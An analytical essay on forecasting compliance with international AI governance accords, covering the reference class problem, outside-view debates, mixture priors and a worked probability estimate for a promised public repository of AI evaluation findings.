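The reference class problem is the difficulty of deciding which group a case belongs to when different groups give it different probabilities. Many philosophers consider it fatal to frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that it also affects versions of the other main accounts of probability, including subjectivism, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. Someone who says "60% is just how confident I am" still has to decide which past cases should influence that confidence.

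Hájek's partial solution is to treat conditional probability as the basic notion. The repository then has one probability given that it is a summit promise and another given that it is an AI promise. The two don't contradict each other, so there is no puzzle about which is the true one. But as Hájek concedes, people still have to decide which one to act on.

The traditional advice, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. AI accords are a narrow enough class but have only three results, while summit promises have plenty of results but cover too many unrelated subjects. More recently, *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem of choosing a class for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million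 policies can check whether its estimates are accurate for every group of customers it cares about, but a forecaster with a dozen accords has too few cases to do the same.

### The dispute over the outside view

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) described a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. They called this the inside view, which bases a forecast on the plans and details of the case at hand, while the outside view starts from how similar cases turned out. On their account, people would be inclined to say that AI accords are unlike anything before them even if that weren't true, which is a reason to be suspicious of the claim.

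Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reviews a large forecasting tournament in which a randomly chosen group received training that included the outside view. The trained forecasters did better, but the training also covered other techniques.

Kahneman later said in McKinsey Quarterly that the outside view gives a rough idea of the answer "if the reference class is properly chosen". A colleague had predicted the outcome of one of their joint projects remarkably well by comparing their team with similar ones, but Kahneman called that accuracy a fluke.

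The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people often skip the step of choosing a suitable reference class. His *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) accepts the experiments that favor forecasting from past cases. In one of them, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they usually finished. Asking about last time works there because the next essay is much like the previous ones, which Yudkowsky compares to drawing another ball from the same barrel.

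Choosing a reference class is harder when the cases differ more. In a debate about whether AI would rapidly improve itself, one person dismissed the idea by grouping it with failed prophecies of a new world. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with earlier jumps in growth, such as farming and industry, and got a very different forecast. Yudkowsky could just as easily have picked the origin of life. He calls this exchange "reference class tennis" and suspects that people choose the class after choosing the conclusion.

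Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single projection. He sees the inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, and thinks forecasters should ask how reliable each way of summarising the cases has been. This is a fair reply, because a forecaster who refuses to use any reference class can also easily reach the conclusion they prefer.

Yudkowsky's barrel suggests a rough test for whether a new accord belongs with past ones, which is that it should differ from them no more than they differ from each other. The G7's promise to support AI adoption by small firms passes, since the group's other promises range from border management to biodiversity. A treaty capping the computing power used to train a model would probably fail, because it would limit private companies, cover a technology with mostly civilian uses and need inspections that nobody has tried,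 and no past agreement combines all three.

Kokotajlo first recommended using the outside view far more, but later became sceptical of the term. His essay *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) lists many things people call the outside view, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound weird. He worries that people trust these methods because of reference class forecasting's good reputation, even though the evidence for it doesn't extend to them. He also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which may rest on a few cases with weaker similarities. By that standard, the comparison between AI and the Biological Weapons Convention is an analogy.

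A critical reviewer of the essay replied that people should say more precisely what they mean rather than abandon a helpful concept because it is misused. Another reader still finds it useful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning about mechanisms. For forecasts about accords, the choice of term matters little. It is more informative to write "66% of 160 scores on G7 promises were full compliance" than "the outside view says 60%", because readers can then see what they would need to dispute.

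### Guest's five reference classes

Forecasters can avoid arguing over a single class by using several. In 2023 Guest, an AI governance researcher, forecast how long it would take to negotiate an agreement that restricts dangerous AI training runs and includes both the United States and China. Guest averaged the negotiating times of five groups of past agreements.

| Reference class | Weight | Average negotiating time |
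|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the US and the USSR or Russia | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years |
| All multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years |

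The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest then lowered it to about four, with a 90% range of two to eight, mainly because fear of catastrophe would make leaders negotiate faster. The forecast assumes that political elites and the public have already become very worried about AI and that the negotiations would eventually succeed if they had enough time. (The second assumption is why it is fair to use only agreements that states actually signed.)

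The choice of classes affected the average more than Guest's adjustment for AI did. Leaving out the inspection agreements would have cut the average from 4.5 years to 3.3, while the adjustment cut it by half a year. Two of the classes also overlap, since the great-power agreements are a subset of all multilateral ones.

Guest couldn't find a good reference class for whether the two countries would seriously negotiate, and instead relied on judgement, multiplying a 60% chance by a 70% chance to get about 40%. Using judgement here seems sensible, because past agreements are a reasonable guide to how long diplomats take but a much worse one to whether governments would want to restrict AI.

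### Giving each answer half the probability

Guest fixed the weights by judgement. A mixture prior also starts with weights, but the results can change them. A forecaster who is undecided about AI accords can put half the probability on Beta(6,4), the historical prior from the earlier illustration, and half on the flat prior, Beta(1,1). The flat half represents the possibility that AI accords are a class of their own, for which the historical record is no guide.

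New data then update the success rate within each half, as before, and shift probability towards whichever half predicted them better. The Bayes factor measures that shift by dividing the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under the other.

Suppose again that 9 of 12 AI accords succeed. Under the flat prior, all thirteen possible results from 0 to 12 are equally likely, so the chance of exactly nine is 1/13, or 7.7%. Under the historical prior it is

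220 × B(15,7)/B(6,4) = 13.6%

where 220 is the number of ways to choose nine accords from twelve and B is the beta function, which scales each Beta curve so that the area under it is 1. The Bayes factor is 13.6/7.7, or about 1.8 in favour of the historical class. Even odds become 1.8 to 1, so the probability of the historical class rises from 50% to 64%.

The forecast is the average of the two updated rates, weighted by those probabilities:

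0.64 × 68% + 0.36 × 71% = 69%.

This is almost the same as the 68% from the historical prior alone. Whether AI accords are a separate class hardly matters when their record is close to the historical rate, but it matters much more when the record is far from that rate.

| Successes in 12 | Bayes factor for the historical class | Probability of the historical class | Forecast from the historical prior alone | Forecast from the mixture |
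|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 2% | 27% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.54 | 35% | 41% | 33% |
| 6 | 1.7 | 63% | 55% | 53% |
| 9 | 1.8 | 64% | 68% | 69% |
| 12 | 0.27 | 21% | 82% | 90% |

The historical prior gives the AI record 12/22 of the weight, or 55%, whatever that record shows. After twelve failures in a row, a forecaster using it would still expect 27% of accords to succeed. With the mixture, a result that is unlikely under the historical prior raises the probability of the flat half, which gives the AI record 12/14 of the weight. Averaged across both halves, the AI record's weight is 66% after nine successes in twelve, 75% after three and 85% after none.

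After nine successes, the starting split makes little difference to the forecast. A forecaster who began with 80% on the historical class would also get 69%, and one who began with 20% would get 70%. The split matters more after three successes, when the same forecasters would get 37% and 30%.

### Why a dozen accords can't settle it

No result from twelve accords could favour the historical class by more than about 2 to 1. Eight successes, the most favourable result, would raise the probability of that class from 50% to 67%. More accords would add little. Even if thousands of them showed that the AI rate was exactly 60%, they would favour the historical class by only 2.5 to 1, because the flat prior also allowed for that rate.

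Evidence that AI accords are a separate class can be much stronger than evidence that they are not. Twelve failures would favour a separate class by about 50 to 1. The test can therefore reveal that AI accords are outliers, but it can never show convincingly that they are ordinary.

Shared signatories weaken the test further. If the twelve accords carry only as much information as 2.8 independent ones, nine successes count as 2.1 and three failures as 0.7. The Bayes factor falls from 1.8 to about 1.5, the probability that AI accords belong to the historical class is 60%, and the forecast is 64%. Three successes in twelve would then give a factor of 0.9, which is practically no evidence.

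The real record, three successes in three, is even less informative. It has a 25.5% chance under the historical prior and a 25% chance under the flat one, a Bayes factor of 1.02. So far, the AI accords provide essentially no evidence about whether they are a class of their own, so a forecaster has to judge that from the arguments about developers, speed and politics.

A more specific alternative would be easier to test. People who think AI accords are a separate class usually have a reason, and it usually implies that the accords will be harder to keep. Beta(2,4), with a mean of 33%, would represent that view better than a flat prior. Nine successes in twelve would then favour the historical class by 4.2 to 1, and three in twelve would favour the separate class by 3.4 to 1.

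Even a large Bayes factor wouldn't be enough to determine γ. If AI accords succeeded unusually often, that could be because governments promised only meetings and reports. Separating the effect of the subject from the difficulty of the promise would require pairing each AI accord with an older one of similar depth, form, verification and membership, ideally before knowing how the AI accord turned out. For the Paris repository, that would mean looking for other shared databases that a small group of governments promised in a non-binding text, and counting how many opened.

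## A complete forecast, from question to number

Will the public repository of evaluation findings promised in Paris on 9 November 2026 exist by 31 December 2027? A careful forecast gives a probability of about 45%. To reach that number, the forecaster uses judgement mainly to decide what would count as the repository and which historical rate to start from.

### Writing the resolution rule

The declaration sets no deadline and names no one to run the repository, so the forecaster has to supply a date and a test. A deadline of the end of 2027 gives the signatories nearly 14 months, close to the roughly one-year period over which the G7 Research Group scores summit promises.

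The test needs more care because a very similar repository already exists. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) presents a common format for evaluation results and a public database that covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks by June 2026. Hugging Face, one of the companies that signed in Paris, hosts the database. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes work that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was doing with the coalition behind the database before the declaration. If the question were only whether a public repository of evaluation results exists, it would have resolved yes before the leaders met.

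A stricter rule resolves yes only if all of these are true on 31 December 2027:

- anyone can open the repository online without paying or asking permission
- at least two signatory governments, or a body acting for them, have publicly identified it as the repository promised in Paris
- it contains evaluation findings from at least three signatories, including at least one government
- those three signatories added findings after 9 November 2026

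The signatories could meet this rule by adopting the existing database and adding their own results. That may be the quickest way for the question to resolve yes. It should count as delivery, although it would be weak evidence that the declaration made a difference.

The rule also has to define who counts as a signatory, because the list has already changed. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, reported six governments and ten companies and noted that the declaration remained open to others. The Government of the Netherlands later listed nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. The simplest solution is to count whoever is on the official list at the deadline.

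### Choosing the historical rate and the spread

The best historical source is the G7's record on summit promises. Individual members complied fully in 66% of cases, but all eight members complied fully with only 20% of promises. The repository needs several willing signatories but not all eighteen, so its rate should be somewhere between these figures, whose midpoint is 43%. No member was scored as fully compliant on the minerals roadmap, the closest precedent, which is a reason to go slightly lower. Forty per cent seems a reasonable start, though 30% or 50% would also be defensible.

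For τ, the spread between fields, 15 points is again a judgement. It gives a prior weight of

m = (0.4 × 0.6)/0.15² − 1 ≈ 10,

so the prior is Beta(4,6).

### Adding the AI record

Dropping the eight tabulated AI accords that have no result yet leaves three successes in three.

Leaving out the Council of Europe convention seems slightly better, though this is debatable, because it still needs national ratifications and the repository doesn't. If included, it would count as a miss under the repository's time limit, since it was not in force 14 months after it opened for signature.

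Because the three successes are so closely related, a correlation ρ of 0.5 is suitable, and they count as 1.5 independent ones. Adding 1.5 successes to the prior gives

(4 + 1.5)/(10 + 1.5) = 48%.

Treating the three as independent would have given 54%, and including the convention as a miss would have given 45%. The choice of τ matters about as much, since a spread of 10 points would give 44% and a spread of 20 points would give 54%.

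The mixture prior then allows for the possibility that AI accords are a class of their own. The repository depends only partly on AI companies, so a 25% chance of a separate class seems fair. If a flat prior represents that class, the 1.5 successes raise its expected success rate to 71%. They also favour it over the historical prior by 1.5 to 1, which raises its probability from 25% to 33%. The forecast becomes

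0.67 × 48% + 0.33 × 71% = 56%.

This increase is somewhat suspect because the flat prior barely discounts the AI record, which consists of a meeting, a discussion process and a network. With the more pessimistic Beta(2,4) prior for the separate class, the forecast would stay at 48%.

### Adjusting for the facts of the case

A forecaster can use the details of a case to justify almost any number, so it helps to limit their influence in advance. A sensible limit is that all the details together may at most double or halve the odds. Starting from 56%, that allows a final forecast between about 39% and 72%.

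Many relevant facts should not change the forecast, because they are equally true of the cases behind the historical rate. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. Nearly all summit promises lack it too, and the G7 rates already reflect that. Stanciuc also notes that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting. Their absence would make the repository less useful, but three signatories are enough to satisfy the rule.

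Some facts favour delivery. The technical work is well advanced, since a signatory already hosts a similar database. The evaluation network has also published shared results before. In one exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested two models in ten languages and ran more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes a further round in July 2025. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that in 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice, which covers how to make evaluations comparable.

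The International AI Safety Report is also an encouraging precedent. GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* recounts that governments launched the report at Bletchley and that an interim version was ready for Seoul six months later. The report is a shared technical product, so it is a better comparison for the repository than another meeting would be. But the report had a chair, Yoshua Bengio, from the start, whereas nobody is in charge of the repository.

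The main reason for doubt is that the declaration asks the network to help make results comparable, but not to run the repository. Only four of the network's ten members (Canada, France, Japan and the UK) signed in Paris, so the other six, including the United States, might not want to host a project they never agreed to. No signatory seems to have named a host or a launch date by early December.

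The French government's attention may not last either. President Macron, who hosted the meeting, leaves office in May 2027. France's previous AI summit also followed up poorly on existing promises. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, its programme left out companies' progress on the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul to publish by then. The UK might take over some of the work. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that it wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, though setting standards is different from creating a repository.

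The favourable facts seem to justify raising the odds by about a third. The missing operator, the change of president and how easy the three AI successes were seem to justify halving them. Together, these adjustments multiply the odds by two-thirds, which lowers the forecast from 56% to 46%.

| Step | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Historical rate for a joint product | 40% |
| Add three AI successes as if independent | 54% |
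| Count them as 1.5 successes instead | 48% |
| Allow a 25% chance that AI accords are a separate class | 56% |
| Adjust for the facts of the case | 46% |

These steps aren't precise enough to distinguish 46% from 45%, so the forecast is about 45%. The historical rate is the weakest input. Starting from 20% or 66% instead of 40%, without the mixture but with the same final adjustment, gives 23% or 61%, so reasonable people could put the forecast anywhere from 25% to 60%.

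The calculation ends near an even chance. A forecaster would have been far too confident after looking only at the AI record, which suggests something close to 100%, or after taking the G7's headline score of 80%.

### When the choice of weight matters

The repository forecast includes only three AI results, too few to show much about the effect of different weights. The illustrative case in the table shows this better. It assumes a historical rate of 60% and twelve AI accords, and compares nine of them succeeding with three of them succeeding.

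| Prior weight (m) | Correlation (ρ) | Weight on the AI record | Forecast after 9 of 12 | Forecast after 3 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 71% | 71% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 53% | 68% | 41% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 36% | 65% | 47% |
| 10 | 0 | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 36% | 65% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 22% | 63% | 52% |
| 95 | 0 | 11% | 62% | 56% |
| 95 | 0.1 | 6% | 61% | 58% |
| 95 | 0.3 | 3% | 60% | 59% |

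After nine successes, the weight on the AI record ranges from 3% to 71%, depending on how closely AI accords are assumed to resemble other agreements, but the forecast ranges only from 60% to 71%. Two people who disagree sharply about that resemblance could still make nearly the same plans. After three successes, the same disagreement produces forecasts from 35% to 59%.

It makes sense to compare the two records before arguing about m and ρ. If they are close, almost any defensible weight will give a similar forecast. If they are far apart, the weight is the most important assumption and a single number hides it, so the forecaster should publish the result for at least two weights.

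The table also shows that m and ρ can substitute for each other. An m of 5 with a ρ of 0.3 gives nearly the same weight as an m of 10 with a ρ of 0.1. Someone who has already chosen a high m because AI accords seem repetitive shouldn't also raise ρ for the same reason.

### A harder question about binding rules

Suppose the question is instead whether at least three signatory governments will bring into force, by the end of 2027, a new law that lets an authority stop the training or release of a frontier model. The same method would again give about 50%, which is absurd.

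The evidence is the weak part of this forecast, because a record of meetings and plans is almost no guide to whether governments will pass laws that could cost their AI companies money. The signatories also didn't promise such laws in Paris, so the rate at which governments keep their promises is the wrong kind of rate to use.

It would be better to start by counting how many such laws the nine governments had brought into force in the 14 months before the declaration. The general direction is also informative. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, while the United States favoured a voluntary approach. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that less than four weeks after Paris, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and other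 developers agreed in the UK to ten "Dumfries House Principles", which are also pledges.

Three signatories (Finland, France and the Netherlands) belong to the EU, so a single EU law could satisfy the question. A forecaster should decide in advance whether such a law counts as three governments or one. If it counts as one, about 5% seems right, with a range from 2% to 10%. A serious AI accident could make this estimate much too low, because parliaments sometimes act quickly after a disaster.

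### Published forecasts on AI agreements

Other people's forecasts are a useful check, although few published ones concern promises as modest as the repository. Most come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. For example, fourteen forecasters had answered Metaculus' *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?* by June 2026, and they put the chance for 2031 at 33%. The table gives this and other Metaculus forecasts from the same month. (The 9% for an agreement to limit frontier AI comes from a separate Metaculus list.)

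| Event | Probability | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A new AI safety organisation with at least three G7 members before 2029 | 49% | 90 |
| An international agency to oversee transformative AI before 2030 | 47% | 87 |
| Mandatory evaluations of AI systems for global catastrophic risks | 45% | 34 |
| The Global Partnership on AI is active in 2031 | 33% | 14 |
| A US–China AI treaty by 2030 | 12% | 31 |
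| A US–China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 | 9% | 144 |
| A US–China treaty to limit artificial general intelligence before 2030 | 5% | 110 |

These forecasts predate the Paris Declaration, and some have moved a lot. Readings of Metaculus' *Will a new international organization focused on AI safety be established* ranged from 35% to 49% across 2025 and 2026. Forecasters also disagree. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) stood at 50%, with a range from 20% to 65%.

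Small differences in a question's wording also affect the forecast. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gave a 26% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, but only a 16% chance that they would be party to one. The gap presumably reflects the chance that they sign a treaty without ratifying it. The forecast for signing had fallen since December 2024, when Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* put it at 35%.

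The Global Partnership figure is surprisingly low. A 33% chance of being active five years later implies a hazard of about 20% a year, while international organisations have historically ended at closer to 1% a year. The forecasters may know about particular problems or expect a merger that would count as an end. There were only fourteen of them, so the forecast may also just be wrong. It shouldn't replace the historical hazard for AI bodies in general.

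The most relevant work on the harder question about binding rules may come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a question on whether a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. One government can do that alone, so it should be more likely than three governments passing new laws.

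Forecasters can also ask an AI system. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that general models are only about six months behind. The repository question is a traditional one, with a date and a yes-or-no answer. Alexander lists conditional questions, such as how a US withdrawal from the evaluation network would change the repository's chances, among the problems still open. Forecasters should give the system the full resolution rule and write down their own number before asking, since it is hard to disagree with a forecast after seeing it.

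### Updating the forecast

One new result from another AI accord should move the repository forecast modestly. If the result were independent of the earlier ones, repeating the whole calculation would raise the forecast from about 45% to 53% after a success and lower it to 37% after a failure. If shared signatories make the result only half as informative as an independent one, the forecast should move by four or five percentage points.

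The kind of promise also matters. If the five working groups in the San Francisco Declaration meet, that will be one more kept promise to meet, and the forecast should barely change. A shared database built by any group of governments should change it much more, even if the database had nothing to do with AI.

If a crisis between the major powers ended three AI accords in the same month, counting three independent failures would exaggerate the evidence, because one event caused them all. It is better to count roughly one failure and raise ρ, since the crisis has shown that the accords can fail together. A higher ρ also reduces the value of past successes as evidence. If the evaluation network were one of the three, the repository would lose its most likely operator, which would justify a much larger cut to the forecast than the count alone.

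News about the repository itself should outweigh all of this. If a signatory named a host and published a launch date, it would be reasonable to double the odds, which would raise the forecast from 45% to 62%.

Silence is evidence too. If on-time deliveries are equally likely to arrive on any day before the deadline, a 45% forecast made in early December 2026 should fall to 29% by mid-June 2027 if nothing has appeared:

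(0.45 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.45 × 0.5) = 29%.

By the end of September the probability should fall to 16%. Governments like to announce agreements at summits, so the actual decline may be slower before a big meeting and steeper after it. If a forecast is still 45% in September without any new evidence, the forecaster has probably forgotten to update it.

### Scoring it

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. A 45% forecast scores 0.30 if the repository appears and 0.20 if it doesn't. A forecast using the G7's 66% would score 0.12 or 0.44, respectively. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

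One result can't show which forecaster had the better method. Even if the true chance for questions like this one were 45%, it would take about 90 independent questions to show reliably that 45% was a better forecast than 66%. There won't be 90 independent AI accords any time soon. Forecasters can learn faster by using the same method on other summit promises, such as the next set that the G7 Research Group scores. They can also record the forecast from the historical rate alone next to the final one. If the final forecasts score worse, forecasters should stop adjusting for individual cases.

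A good score on an easy question is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) included a subquestion about 2025, which resolved no. The community scored 98.2 on a scale where a perfect forecast gets 100 and a forecast of 50% gets zero. Almost nobody expected a treaty that soon, so the score shows little about how good the same people's forecasts for 2030 are.

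### Errors and how to spot them

| Error | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The question asks about something that already exists | The rule would have resolved yes on the day of signing |
| The historical rate measures a different outcome | Its source counts withdrawals or average scores, while the question is about delivery |
| Open promises count as kept or broken | The AI success rate changes sharply when they are removed |
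| The historical record has far too much weight | Twelve AI failures in a row would hardly move the forecast |
| One diplomatic process counts as several successes | Cancelling a single meeting would have undone more than one of them |
| Easy promises stand in for hard ones | Every success is a meeting or a document, but the question is about changing conduct |
| The same fact counts twice | It appears both in the choice of historical rate and in the final adjustment |
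| The story has replaced the base rate | The final adjustment more than doubles or halves the odds |
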